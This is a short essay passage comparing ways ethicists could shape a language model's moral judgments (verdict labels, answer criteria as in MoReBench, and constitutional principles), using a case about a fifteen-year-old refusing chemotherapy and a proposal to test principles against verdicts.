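Ethicists who want to influence a language model can label verdicts, write the reasons a good answer should consider, or write general principles. They may disagree about a case, such as whether to let a fifteen-year-old refuse chemotherapy.

If the ethicists label cases with verdicts, their labels contradict each other. A verdict also carries little information, so they would have to judge many cases before anyone could tell what they disagree about. But verdicts are easy to check, since other ethicists can judge the same cases. A system that has to act without asking anyone must also eventually reach a verdict.

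If the two ethicists write criteria for answers, as in *MoReBench*, both will probably want an answer to discuss how well the girl understands her illness and how likely the treatment is to cure her. A chatbot trained on such criteria could help her parents and doctors think through the decision without itself taking a side. But an answer can mention every consideration and still weigh them badly. To penalise bad weighing, the ethicists have to write down how the considerations should be weighed, and they are likely to disagree again about that.

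A list of principles is the shortest option. In constitutional AI, developers write such a list, and a language model uses it to judge answers in place of many human annotators. Anyone can read the list and object to it. But both ethicists might endorse "respect the wishes of mature minors" and still disagree about whether this girl is mature. The model has to interpret "mature", and its interpretation comes largely from pretraining rather than from the ethicists. Christian and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that two language models would apply the same principle differently.

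Schuster and Kilov think that neither human preferences nor written principles give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a model's controversial verdicts. They distinguish accepting a verdict because the system is probably right, as a patient might trust a surgeon, from accepting it because a fair procedure produced it, as a voter might accept an election she lost. A panel of ethicists offers at most the first kind of reason. Publishing the panel's principles makes the system easier to criticise, but it doesn't give the system authority over people who object, because nobody elected the panel.

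These methods work better together, because each ethicist's principles can be tested against her own verdicts. She would judge a set of cases and separately write down her principles. A language model that had never seen her verdicts would then apply her principles to the same cases. If its verdicts differed from hers, either her principles leave out something she cares about or the model interprets them differently than she does. Repeating the test with a language model from another family would help show which.
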